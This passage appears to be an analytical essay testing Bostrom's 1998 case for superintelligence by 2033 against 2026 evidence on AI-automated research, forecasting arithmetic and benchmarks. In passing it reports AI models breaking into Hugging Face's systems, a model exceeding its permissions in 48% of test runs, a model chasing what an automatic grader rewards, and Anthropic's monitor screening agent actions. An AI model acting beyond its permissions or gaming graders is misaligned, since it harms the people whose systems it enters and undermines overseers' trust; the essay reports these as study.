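Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones to keep going. Programs can check their own results in coding and mathematics, so AI can practise there without people, but progress in less clear-cut work might stay slow for lack of data. The result could be a machine that outdoes every programmer and mathematician but has ordinary judgement and social skills, which would not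 be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Hutter notes that the philosopher David Chalmers listed a similar worry in 2010 among the possible obstacles to runaway progress.

The economists themselves reply that a system that is excellent only at research might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would quickly help everywhere else. Uneven abilities could even shorten Bostrom's gap, because if AI is already far ahead of people in most fields by the time it reaches their level in the last one, only that last field still has to improve. The feedback would also have begun earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic for overlooking, in a risk report, that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

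### How much AI research AI does

In 1998 Bostrom could only speculate about the feedback loop, but by 2026 companies were publishing figures on it. Anthropic's index sorts the company's research and development work by level of automation, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or did large parts under close direction for more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

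Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the findings. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had almost no room left to improve. In another Anthropic comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, a 2026 model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

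Anthropic compiled the index from its own Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can verify little of it. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and still save little time if those tasks were easy or if people spent hours checking them. Staff can be surveyed about speed directly, but their answers are unreliable. METR's own research has found that people judge such effects poorly, and a well-known 2025 trial found that AI tools made software engineers less productive.

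Expert opinion was divided before these figures appeared. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop at which some participants thought automated research could speed up progress dramatically, while others saw it as one more software tool. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

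METR has since looked for the effect in the models themselves. From August to October 2026 it had access to Anthropic's training and computing data, interviews with staff and results for unreleased models. Its report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). The true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Growth in computing did not explain the speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

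This is the best evidence so far that the loop Bostrom described exists, but it has serious weaknesses:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors.
- The index of test results covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look better.

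Globaia notes that Anthropic had published a lower figure, mainly because it left out the newest unreleased models. If the speed-up is real, it came mostly from AI assisting people, and a human-level AI working alone might add more. Doubling the pace turns ten years of ordinary progress into five, but nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

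### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The pace of AI progress can rise and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff, computers or other outside inputs. By their figures, better algorithms had cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 by 2026.

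The economists measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. In past data, making training 2.7 times as efficient raised a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make AI research at least 2.7 times as productive. This threshold rests on the economists' assumption that research effort and efficiency grow at the same rate, since each has roughly tripled every year. It works out to about 15% more research productivity per point.

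They then estimated the actual gain from each point. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude did in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and engineers' work is only part of what research needs.

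This result is tentative because changing one input can reverse it. The paper also lists a recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate, if research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The economists call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point is rising. Two of them write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

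Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would follow "soon" after human-level AI does not depend on a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI. If people keep adding chips and researchers, AI can continue to improve even as the returns from feedback fade. But "soon" could mean months only if the loop sustains itself. Otherwise, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on the same slow inputs as the rest of his forecast.

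### Would people build it?

Bostrom had argued only that superintelligence would soon be feasible, so he also had to show that people would want it. He expected large profits at every step, from better medicines to machines that do boring or dangerous jobs, and he thought militaries had strong reasons of their own to pursue it. He saw no natural point at which opponents could argue for stopping development. Up to the human level, he wrote, these incentives would "easily overpower" any resistance.

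He thought that strong political opposition was conceivable beyond that level, but that development would probably continue even if policymakers could not be sure that AI was safe. In his view, some people would not mind if machines gradually replaced humans, and others would want the profits or the power too much for a ban to succeed.

Hutter agreed with most of this in 2012. He thought a lack of will was the most likely thing to prevent runaway progress, though still not very likely. He compared the problem with climate change, where governments find it very hard to act against market forces, and expected that stopping people from building faster computers would be even harder.

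### The calls to slow down in 2026

The first serious test came in September 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes how the debate grew after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for regulation and a broader slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but argued that companies would manage it safely on their own. OpenAI had already paused some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

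President Donald Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. His response and the companies' reasoning both fit Bostrom's prediction that a collective decision to stop would fail. According to The Next Web, Anthropic argued that if one laboratory paused alone, it would only change who was in the lead. It wanted a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and check on each other. According to Cunningham and colleagues, rivals find it hard to hold back because, during a rapid acceleration, a company or country could turn a small lead in skill into a large lead in power.

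Financial incentives still favored faster development. Diario Popular reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market while METR was studying how fast Anthropic's models improved. METR found no slowdown in October, but models take months to develop, so it was too early for the September appeals to affect the results.

The appeals were also for a slower pace or a temporary pause, not for a permanent halt at some level of ability. This supports Bostrom's remark about the missing stopping point, since people who wanted to hold AI back still had no obvious level at which to stop it.

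Bostrom wrote of "technophobes" and political forces, and did not foresee that in 2026 some of the most prominent calls for restraint would come from the people building the systems, while the US president opposed those calls. He also expected serious resistance only when AI was around the human level, but OpenAI stopped some of its training before then because of something its models had already done. A pause by a developer does not fit neatly into his account, which set resistance against commercial forces.

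Bostrom also did not consider what partial safeguards companies might adopt if they could not guarantee safety. For example, Anthropic uses an automatic monitor to check every action its AI agents try to take on its main internal platform before the action goes ahead. Mint reports that in August 2026 the monitor assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development.

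People have also resisted data centres for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. That is small compared with what the industry spends, but if progress depends on ever more computing, opponents can slow AI down by blocking data centres.

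## Turning the case into a probability

In 1998, Bostrom gave dates for the hardware and the neuroscience, but he did not say how likely superintelligence was by 2033. In the revised text, the "first third" of the century appears only in the abstract. In the conclusion, he judged each part of the case separately. He wrote that fast enough hardware would "likely" exist within the first quarter of the century, and that it was "not implausible" that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within fifteen years. He also thought people would probably build superintelligence even without a guarantee that it would be harmless.

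### What the postscripts changed

The first postscript, from October 1998, covers only hardware. Besides IBM's new supercomputer, Bostrom reported that Irvine Sensors had found a way to stack chips, which allows more connections between them. A shortage of connections had held back neural networks built in hardware. Both developments suggested a slightly earlier date, but neither was evidence of progress on the software.

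In August 2000 Bostrom took IBM's plans for Blue Gene as a sign that hardware was ahead of schedule, but he left the software date at 2012.

Good news about hardware could not raise the overall probability by much, because Bostrom already thought the hardware was likely to arrive in time. Suppose he had given the hardware a 90% chance of arriving in time, and everything else a 50% chance once the hardware existed. The overall probability would be 45%, and certainty about the hardware would raise it only to 50%.

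By the third postscript, in October 2005, the fastest computer had passed Bostrom's lower estimate for the brain, but he also gave the much higher Blue Brain figure of 2 × 10^19 ops. He did not turn this figure into a date. Starting from the 2005 record of 2.6 × 10^14 ops, his two doubling times give early 2022 and early 2030, compared with 2015 and 2024 for his original upper estimate. A simulation of this kind could still have run before 2033, but with little time left in the slower case.

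He reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, although neuroscience was advancing quickly. He wrote that much of the paper could now be rewritten to include what people had learned in eight years. He did not rewrite it or say whether the neuroscience was still on course for 2012.

Once supercomputers passed the lower estimate, slow hardware also became a less convincing explanation for the lack of progress. If 10^14 ops was enough, somebody could in principle have run a human-level program on BlueGene/L in 2005, but nobody had such a program. This was only weak evidence against the forecast, since Bostrom had allowed seven more years for the neuroscience and up to ten for AI researchers to get a machine that fast. But it ruled out the earliest dates his hardware figures allowed.

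In March 2008, Bostrom finally estimated the chance of superintelligence by 2033, putting it at less than 50%, all things considered. He explained that he had deliberately chosen the word "case", and that outlining a case for something does not deny that there is also a case against it. He still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

### Clarification or retreat?

The body of the paper mostly supports Bostrom's explanation. If he had been sure of his conclusion, he would hardly have called the date for its most important step "a wild guess" or the step itself merely "not implausible". The 2008 figure is also consistent with what he wrote at the time. *Predictions from Philosophy?* gave a better than even chance of superintelligence by about 2037, which is compatible with a less than even chance by 2033.

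The abstract is harder to reconcile with the explanation. In it, Bostrom described his subject as the case for believing that "we will have" superhuman AI in the first third of the century, and people don't normally believe something will happen if they give it less than a 50% chance. The body of the paper answers objections but does not set out a case against. In 2000 he also wrote that progress was on "schedule", which suggests that he was treating the dates as a timetable. Readers could have taken the paper as a prediction for ten years before he corrected them.

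The postscript does not show what Bostrom believed in 1998. He wrote that he "would" assign less than 50%, which describes his view in 2008, after a decade without a breakthrough in general AI. He may have held that view all along or lowered his estimate since 1998. Either way, his explanation of the word "case" is believable, and the abstract was misleading.

"Less than 50%" is also vague. It covers both 45% and 5%, which would justify very different plans. Bostrom's advice to take the date seriously suggests that he did not mean a tiny probability, but he was no more specific.

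### Multiplying the steps

All the steps have to succeed for the conclusion to come true, so a reader can estimate its probability by multiplying theirs. Five steps with an 80% chance each give

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

An argument can therefore have an unlikely conclusion even if each step is likely. Each of the five steps would need a probability of about 87% for the conclusion to reach 50%.

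Bostrom's steps were not equally likely. The table sets his wording beside percentages that are only illustrations, since he gave none:

| Step | Bostrom's wording | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware as fast as a brain by 2025 | "likely" | 85% |
| Leading AI laboratories get it within ten years | "should be available" | 90% |
| Neuroscientists know enough by 2012 | "not implausible" | 50% |
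| Superintelligence soon follows human-level AI | "will not be long" | 80% |
| People choose to build it | "pretty confidently" yes | 90% |
| All five | none | 28% |

With these figures, the total depends most on the software. Raising the software estimate from 50% to certainty would double the total to 55%, while certainty about the hardware would raise it only to 32%. A reader in 1998 who accepted all of Bostrom's hedged judgements could already have arrived at the "less than 50%" given in the last postscript.

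But the calculation is too strict about timing. Superintelligence could exist by 2033 even if the neuroscience was not ready by 2012. If the neuroscience had been ten years late, eleven years would still have been left for the remaining work. The table should therefore use the chance of having the software by some time in the 2020s, which must be at least as high as the chance of having it by 2012.

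### Why the product can be wrong

Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Suppose AI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. Each of five steps has a 95% chance of succeeding if it is easy and a 65% chance if it is hard. The average for each step is still 80%. But the chance that all five succeed is 77% in the easy case and 12% in the hard one, which averages to 44%, compared with 33% from plain multiplication.

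Several of Bostrom's steps are connected in this way. Faster computers would help neuroscientists run bigger simulations, and progress in software would encourage funding agencies to buy AI researchers better machines.

A connection between steps can also lower the total probability. Bostrom thought that strong political opposition might appear once AI was near the human level, in which case success at the earlier steps would make the last one less likely. To account for both kinds of connection, we can estimate how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones have succeeded*. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer however the steps are connected. They are hard to estimate, because doing so means imagining a world in which several surprising things have already happened.

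The second problem is that a step may have more than one way to succeed. Bostrom wrote that there were several approaches to the software and that imitating the brain was one of them. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* he described a second, scanning a preserved brain in fine detail and running the result on a computer, and he added that somebody might find a faster way that nobody had thought of yet. Suppose imitation has a 50% chance, scanning 10% and an unknown method 40%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

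0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27,

so the chance of getting the software somehow is 73%. The routes are probably not independent, because whatever makes one hard may make the others hard too. In the extreme case, where scanning and the unknown method can succeed only if imitation does, the chance falls back to 50%.

Unknown routes mattered a great deal. By 2012 backpropagation had begun to succeed without the advances in neuroscience that Bostrom's plan relied on. A forecaster who had multiplied together the probabilities of the steps in that plan would have given no weight to success by another route.

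### Ten conditions and a result of 0.4%

The best-known recent attempt to forecast AI by multiplication is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. Their target was AI that can do almost all valuable work for $25 an hour or less and is already in use on a large scale. They gave each condition a probability that assumes the ones above it hold:

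| Condition for 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| An hour of human-level work costs under $25 | 16% |
| Good robots are cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Regulators do not stop it | 70% |
| AI systems do not themselves cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not stop it | 70% |
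| A pandemic does not stop it | 90% |
| An economic depression does not stop it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The contest's judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. If ten equally likely conditions all had to hold, each would need a probability between 79% and 92% to give a result in that range.

The usual criticism of such estimates is that almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough stages, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each. This put Trump's overall chance at 2%, but he won the nomination. People tend to forget that surviving one stage is evidence about the next, overlook other routes to the outcome, and hesitate to give a probability as high as 98% even when it is justified.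 If a forecaster splits a nearly certain condition into five parts and cautiously gives each 90%, the estimate for the whole can fall to 59%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism and conceded that a product of ten probabilities will nearly always be low. They replied that their conditions are general enough to include many routes, although they firmly assumed that the AI will run on ordinary transistors. They also said they had estimated each probability assuming the earlier conditions had been met. For example, they thought a world close to achieving this kind of AI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also face a higher risk of war.

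That is a reasonable defence, but it does not remove the problem, because two of their conditions depend on the same uncertain number, the brain's computing speed. They estimated that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 1,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate, although they allowed for AI needing far more or far less. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, enough 8-bit computing for Bostrom's upper estimate costs about $620,000, or $24 an hour over three years of continuous use, before electricity. At 10^20 operations per second, it would cost about $24,000 an hour. If Bostrom's figure is right, the cost condition is already close to being met, and industry would also need far fewer chips. Setting both conditions to 95% and leaving the other eight alone raises the result about twelvefold, from 0.4% to about 5%, which is still low.

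Their result is also weak evidence about Bostrom's claim, because the two forecasts have different targets. A superintelligence in his sense could exist as one enormously expensive machine with no robots. Without the conditions on cost, robots and mass production, the probabilities of the remaining seven multiply to 9%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' list lacks Bostrom's requirement that AI be much smarter than the best humans, so a proper estimate for superintelligence would have to add it.

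### Bostrom's later dates

Much of what Bostrom wrote about AI timelines after 1998 concerns human-level AI, but people sometimes quote it as if it were about superintelligence. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which he wrote in about 2000 and published in 2003, he argued that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century", but he gave no percentage. He argued mainly that ruling out such machines by 2050 would be a big assumption.

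Bostrom was more cautious about hardware than before, allowing two years for each doubling, but still expected the fastest computer to reach his upper estimate before 2019. That date depends on IBM delivering Blue Gene at its promised speed in 2005. If the calculation starts instead from the fastest machine he knew of, which ran at about 10^13 ops, the same doubling time gives 2026 or 2027.

Bostrom expected humans and machines to be roughly equal only briefly. He calculated that if speed doubled every two years, machines could think over a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of reaching the human level. He called the timing of this second stage "somewhat uncertain" and admitted that research might bring diminishing returns. In his conclusion, he wrote that nobody had good grounds to dismiss the possibility of greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years, a much weaker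 claim than that it would probably arrive.

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups of AI researchers and conference participants when they expected high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 170 people replied, roughly a third of those asked. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. For superintelligence, the median answers were a 10% chance within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 75% within thirty years.

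A straight line between the first two answers gives about a one-in-three chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2033. The chance of superintelligence by then must be lower, since most respondents did not expect it to follow at once. The survey is therefore clearly consistent with Bostrom's 2008 statement. But some of its participants had chosen to attend conferences on general AI, and participants were asked to assume that no major disaster would interrupt science. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who did count such disasters, estimated a more than 40% chance that war, a pandemic or a depression would stop the kind of AI they had in mind.

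Bostrom used the survey in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes his summary, which gave human-level machine intelligence "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, with some chance of coming much sooner or much later. Superintelligence might then follow "perhaps fairly soon". In 1998 he had written, without the "perhaps", that there would soon be superintelligence. He also said in the book that the survey's median answers left too little room for late dates, and that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075 seemed too low to him.

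Others doubted the second stage more than he did. Brundage cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity that also limits human intelligence. Computers would then be as smart as people and know far more, but would not become superintelligent. Such an objection lowers the probability of going from human-level AI to superintelligence, but doesn't change the date for human-level AI.

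Bostrom's recent remarks suggest that he now expects AI sooner. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that he told the London Standard in 2025 that "it's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be on the way to artificial general intelligence, which Al-Sibai defines as AI that is as intelligent as humans. The remark included no date. In an undated interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, Bostrom described existing systems as already close to the human level. He still spoke of superintelligence as something to prepare for, and thought that steady improvement made preparation easier than a sudden discovery would have.

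Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of Bostrom's July 2026 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, reports that the two agreed superintelligence itself could arrive within a few years rather than decades. Bostrom pointed out that computing power for AI was growing by about 240% a year, doubling roughly every seven months, which is much faster than either rate he used in 1998. He also doubted that companies would slow down voluntarily, so he still seems confident about the last step of his original argument. The summary is weaker evidence than his own wording would be, particularly for a claim about what "could" happen.

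IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reports Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI might eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. This is his most widely advertised number of 2026, but it concerns what such AI could do once it exists, not when superintelligence will arrive.

| Year | Target | Date | How likely |
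|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98, *Predictions from Philosophy?* | superintelligence | about 2037 | over 50% |
| 1998, superintelligence paper | superintelligence | 2033 | no probability |
| 2003, *Futures* article | human-level AI | about 2050 | "might well" |
| 2008, last postscript | superintelligence | 2033 | under 50% |
| 2014, book | human-level AI | mid-century | "fairly sizeable chance" |
| 2025, London Standard | human-level AI | none | "on the track towards" it |
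| 2026, Rogan podcast | superintelligence | within a few years | possible |

Only two of these statements include a percentage, and both are more than fifteen years old. Other forecasters are more precise. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), one researcher puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and the other puts it at over 50%. Bostrom's recent remarks do not show whether he would now put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 above 50%, since a person can think it might arrive in a few years and still think it probably won't.

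## Checking the 2033 date against AI in 2026

It is too early to call Bostrom's forecast right or wrong, because the end of 2033 is still seven years away. He defined superintelligence as far outdoing the best humans in nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. As of December 2026, no publicly known system meets that definition. AI comes closest in mathematics but still falls short in ordinary office work. Its wisdom and social skills are the hardest to judge, because few tests measure them.

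The newest models came out in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18 November). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 reached first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 65. It needs its most expensive setting to reach that score. One setting lower, it ties with its rivals at 62, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

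### Scientific creativity

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. Generations of leading mathematicians had failed to prove it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

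Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Experts also have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and makes no hidden assumptions, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Two organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept a wrong argument.

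The certificate covers only the original hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge says he has also proved a broader version. It also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who noted that no human fully understands the proof yet. The proof originally ran to about 17 million lines of code. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, and the shorter version may be easier to follow.

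A computer check cannot show who had the ideas, but Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. This is strong evidence that AI can now find proofs that the best mathematicians could not, but weaker evidence that it can decide by itself which problems and approaches are worth pursuing.

Credit for an earlier result is also hard to divide. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and wrote it out fully in Lean. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Alpöge hours earlier. Their work built on a research programme two other mathematicians had started.

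METR tried to test research judgement more directly in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on the day Alpöge released his proof. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

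The result is better on TasteVal, a test meant to measure taste in choosing experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score so far. Mowshowitz cautions that the test may instead measure skill in designing experiments, and that some of its material may have leaked.

Mathematics is also one of the few fields in which a program can check results. A biologist has to test a new idea by experiment, and an idea for a better institution may take years to test. Bostrom's definition covers "practically every field", so superhuman proofs meet only a small part of it.

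### General competence

METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured by how long they would take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week. This length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The tasks in such tests are tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research there than the trend suggests. The length of the tasks AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. Naam's data come from the companies themselves, but they describe the work that the benchmarks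 are meant to represent.

Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The models therefore fall well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to be far better than the best employee.

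AI models do well at operating a computer. By Anthropic's own figures, reported in TecAdmin, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. Models are worse at handling physical objects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, about twice the previous best.

Reliability is another weakness. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have a 91% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. An analyst with that error rate, about one wrong answer in eleven, would need someone to check all their work.

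### Wisdom and social skills

Bostrom did not define wisdom. In ordinary use, it includes knowing which goals are worth having, seeing what matters in an unfamiliar situation, and recognising when to stop. Researchers have tested a few of these abilities.

METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would exceed its permissions. It reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face break-in, so the test may cover little beyond the kind of mistake the company already knew about.

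Mowshowitz thinks the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it tends to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward. He bases this on his own impressions and comments from other users, some of whom praise the model highly. But none of the staff who tried it on real work at Every, a 30-person media company, switched to it.

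Persuasion is the easiest social skill for researchers to measure. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those facts, it did about as well as people. The human debaters were ordinary participants, while Bostrom's standard is the best humans. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do considerably better.

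Changing someone's mind in ten minutes is also a small part of social skill. No standard test measures whether an AI system can keep a team together for a year, settle a family dispute, or give advice that people still value a decade later. The results would take too long, and judges would disagree about which results were good. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how far AI is from meeting this part of the definition.

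### One model, two scores

Even a very high benchmark score may not settle Bostrom's question. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them.

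A model needs a harness to play, which is software that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the provider's harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and the software compresses long histories so that the model can go on using them. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

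| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, Astra scores 36 points higher in a harness that keeps its reasoning between moves than in the standard one, which discards it. Raising the effort from none to maximum adds 27.5 points in the standard harness but only two in the other. The amount of reasoning mattered less than whether Astra could keep it. People playing the games can remember earlier thoughts, so the standard harness puts Astra at a disadvantage that the human players did not have.

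The standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the other score shows what a model can do with tools its maker designed for it. Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra's score is 8 times Sol's, rather than 13 times. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness affected Sol's score.

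Bostrom did not mind how a superintelligence was built, so the higher score is the fairer one for his purposes. It is still weak evidence about superintelligence. Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize had not selected its players for skill. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems that call for wisdom. ARC Prize regards the result as a major advance but says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

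GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 70.3% and 100%. Every's staff disliked this model, so a model can score better even though some people find it less useful. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, because a small increase in score might reflect a huge or trivial increase in ability. On this view, we can't find the distance to superintelligence by extending a line of benchmark scores.

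### Looser uses of the word

Many people now use "superintelligence" to mean much less than Bostrom did. The Lean FRO's list of milestones describes Aristotle, a program that Harmonic released in October 2025, as "a mathematical superintelligence". Another company, Axiom, started that month with the goal of building a "quantitative super-intelligence". Neither phrase implies social skills. In 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used "personal superintelligence" to mean an assistant that helps each user with their own goals.

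A 2025 bill on testing advanced AI, from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also set a lower standard for superintelligence than Bostrom's. It defined artificial superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance in most areas. In Bostrom's terms, a system that only matched people would be closer to human-level AI. A company or government could therefore announce superintelligence before 2033 without his forecast having come true.

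### Forecasts and what they predict

The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI, and both have lower targets than Bostrom's. The "weakly general" system must be a single program that can pass a Turing test, answer common-sense questions, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The stronger question requires a program to pass a longer and tougher Turing test, direct a robot to assemble a model car, and score highly on academic and programming tests. An average person with a wide education could do much of this, so neither date is a forecast of superintelligence. Metaculus asks separately how long superintelligence will take to follow.

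In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the scenario with the fastest progress, AI writes prize-worthy novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human programmer. The experts gave it an average probability of about 23%. This scenario is much closer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than the Metaculus questions are, though it does not include wisdom and is set three years before his 2033 deadline.

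The AI Futures Project separates its targets most carefully:

| Target | What the system can do | Compared with Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|
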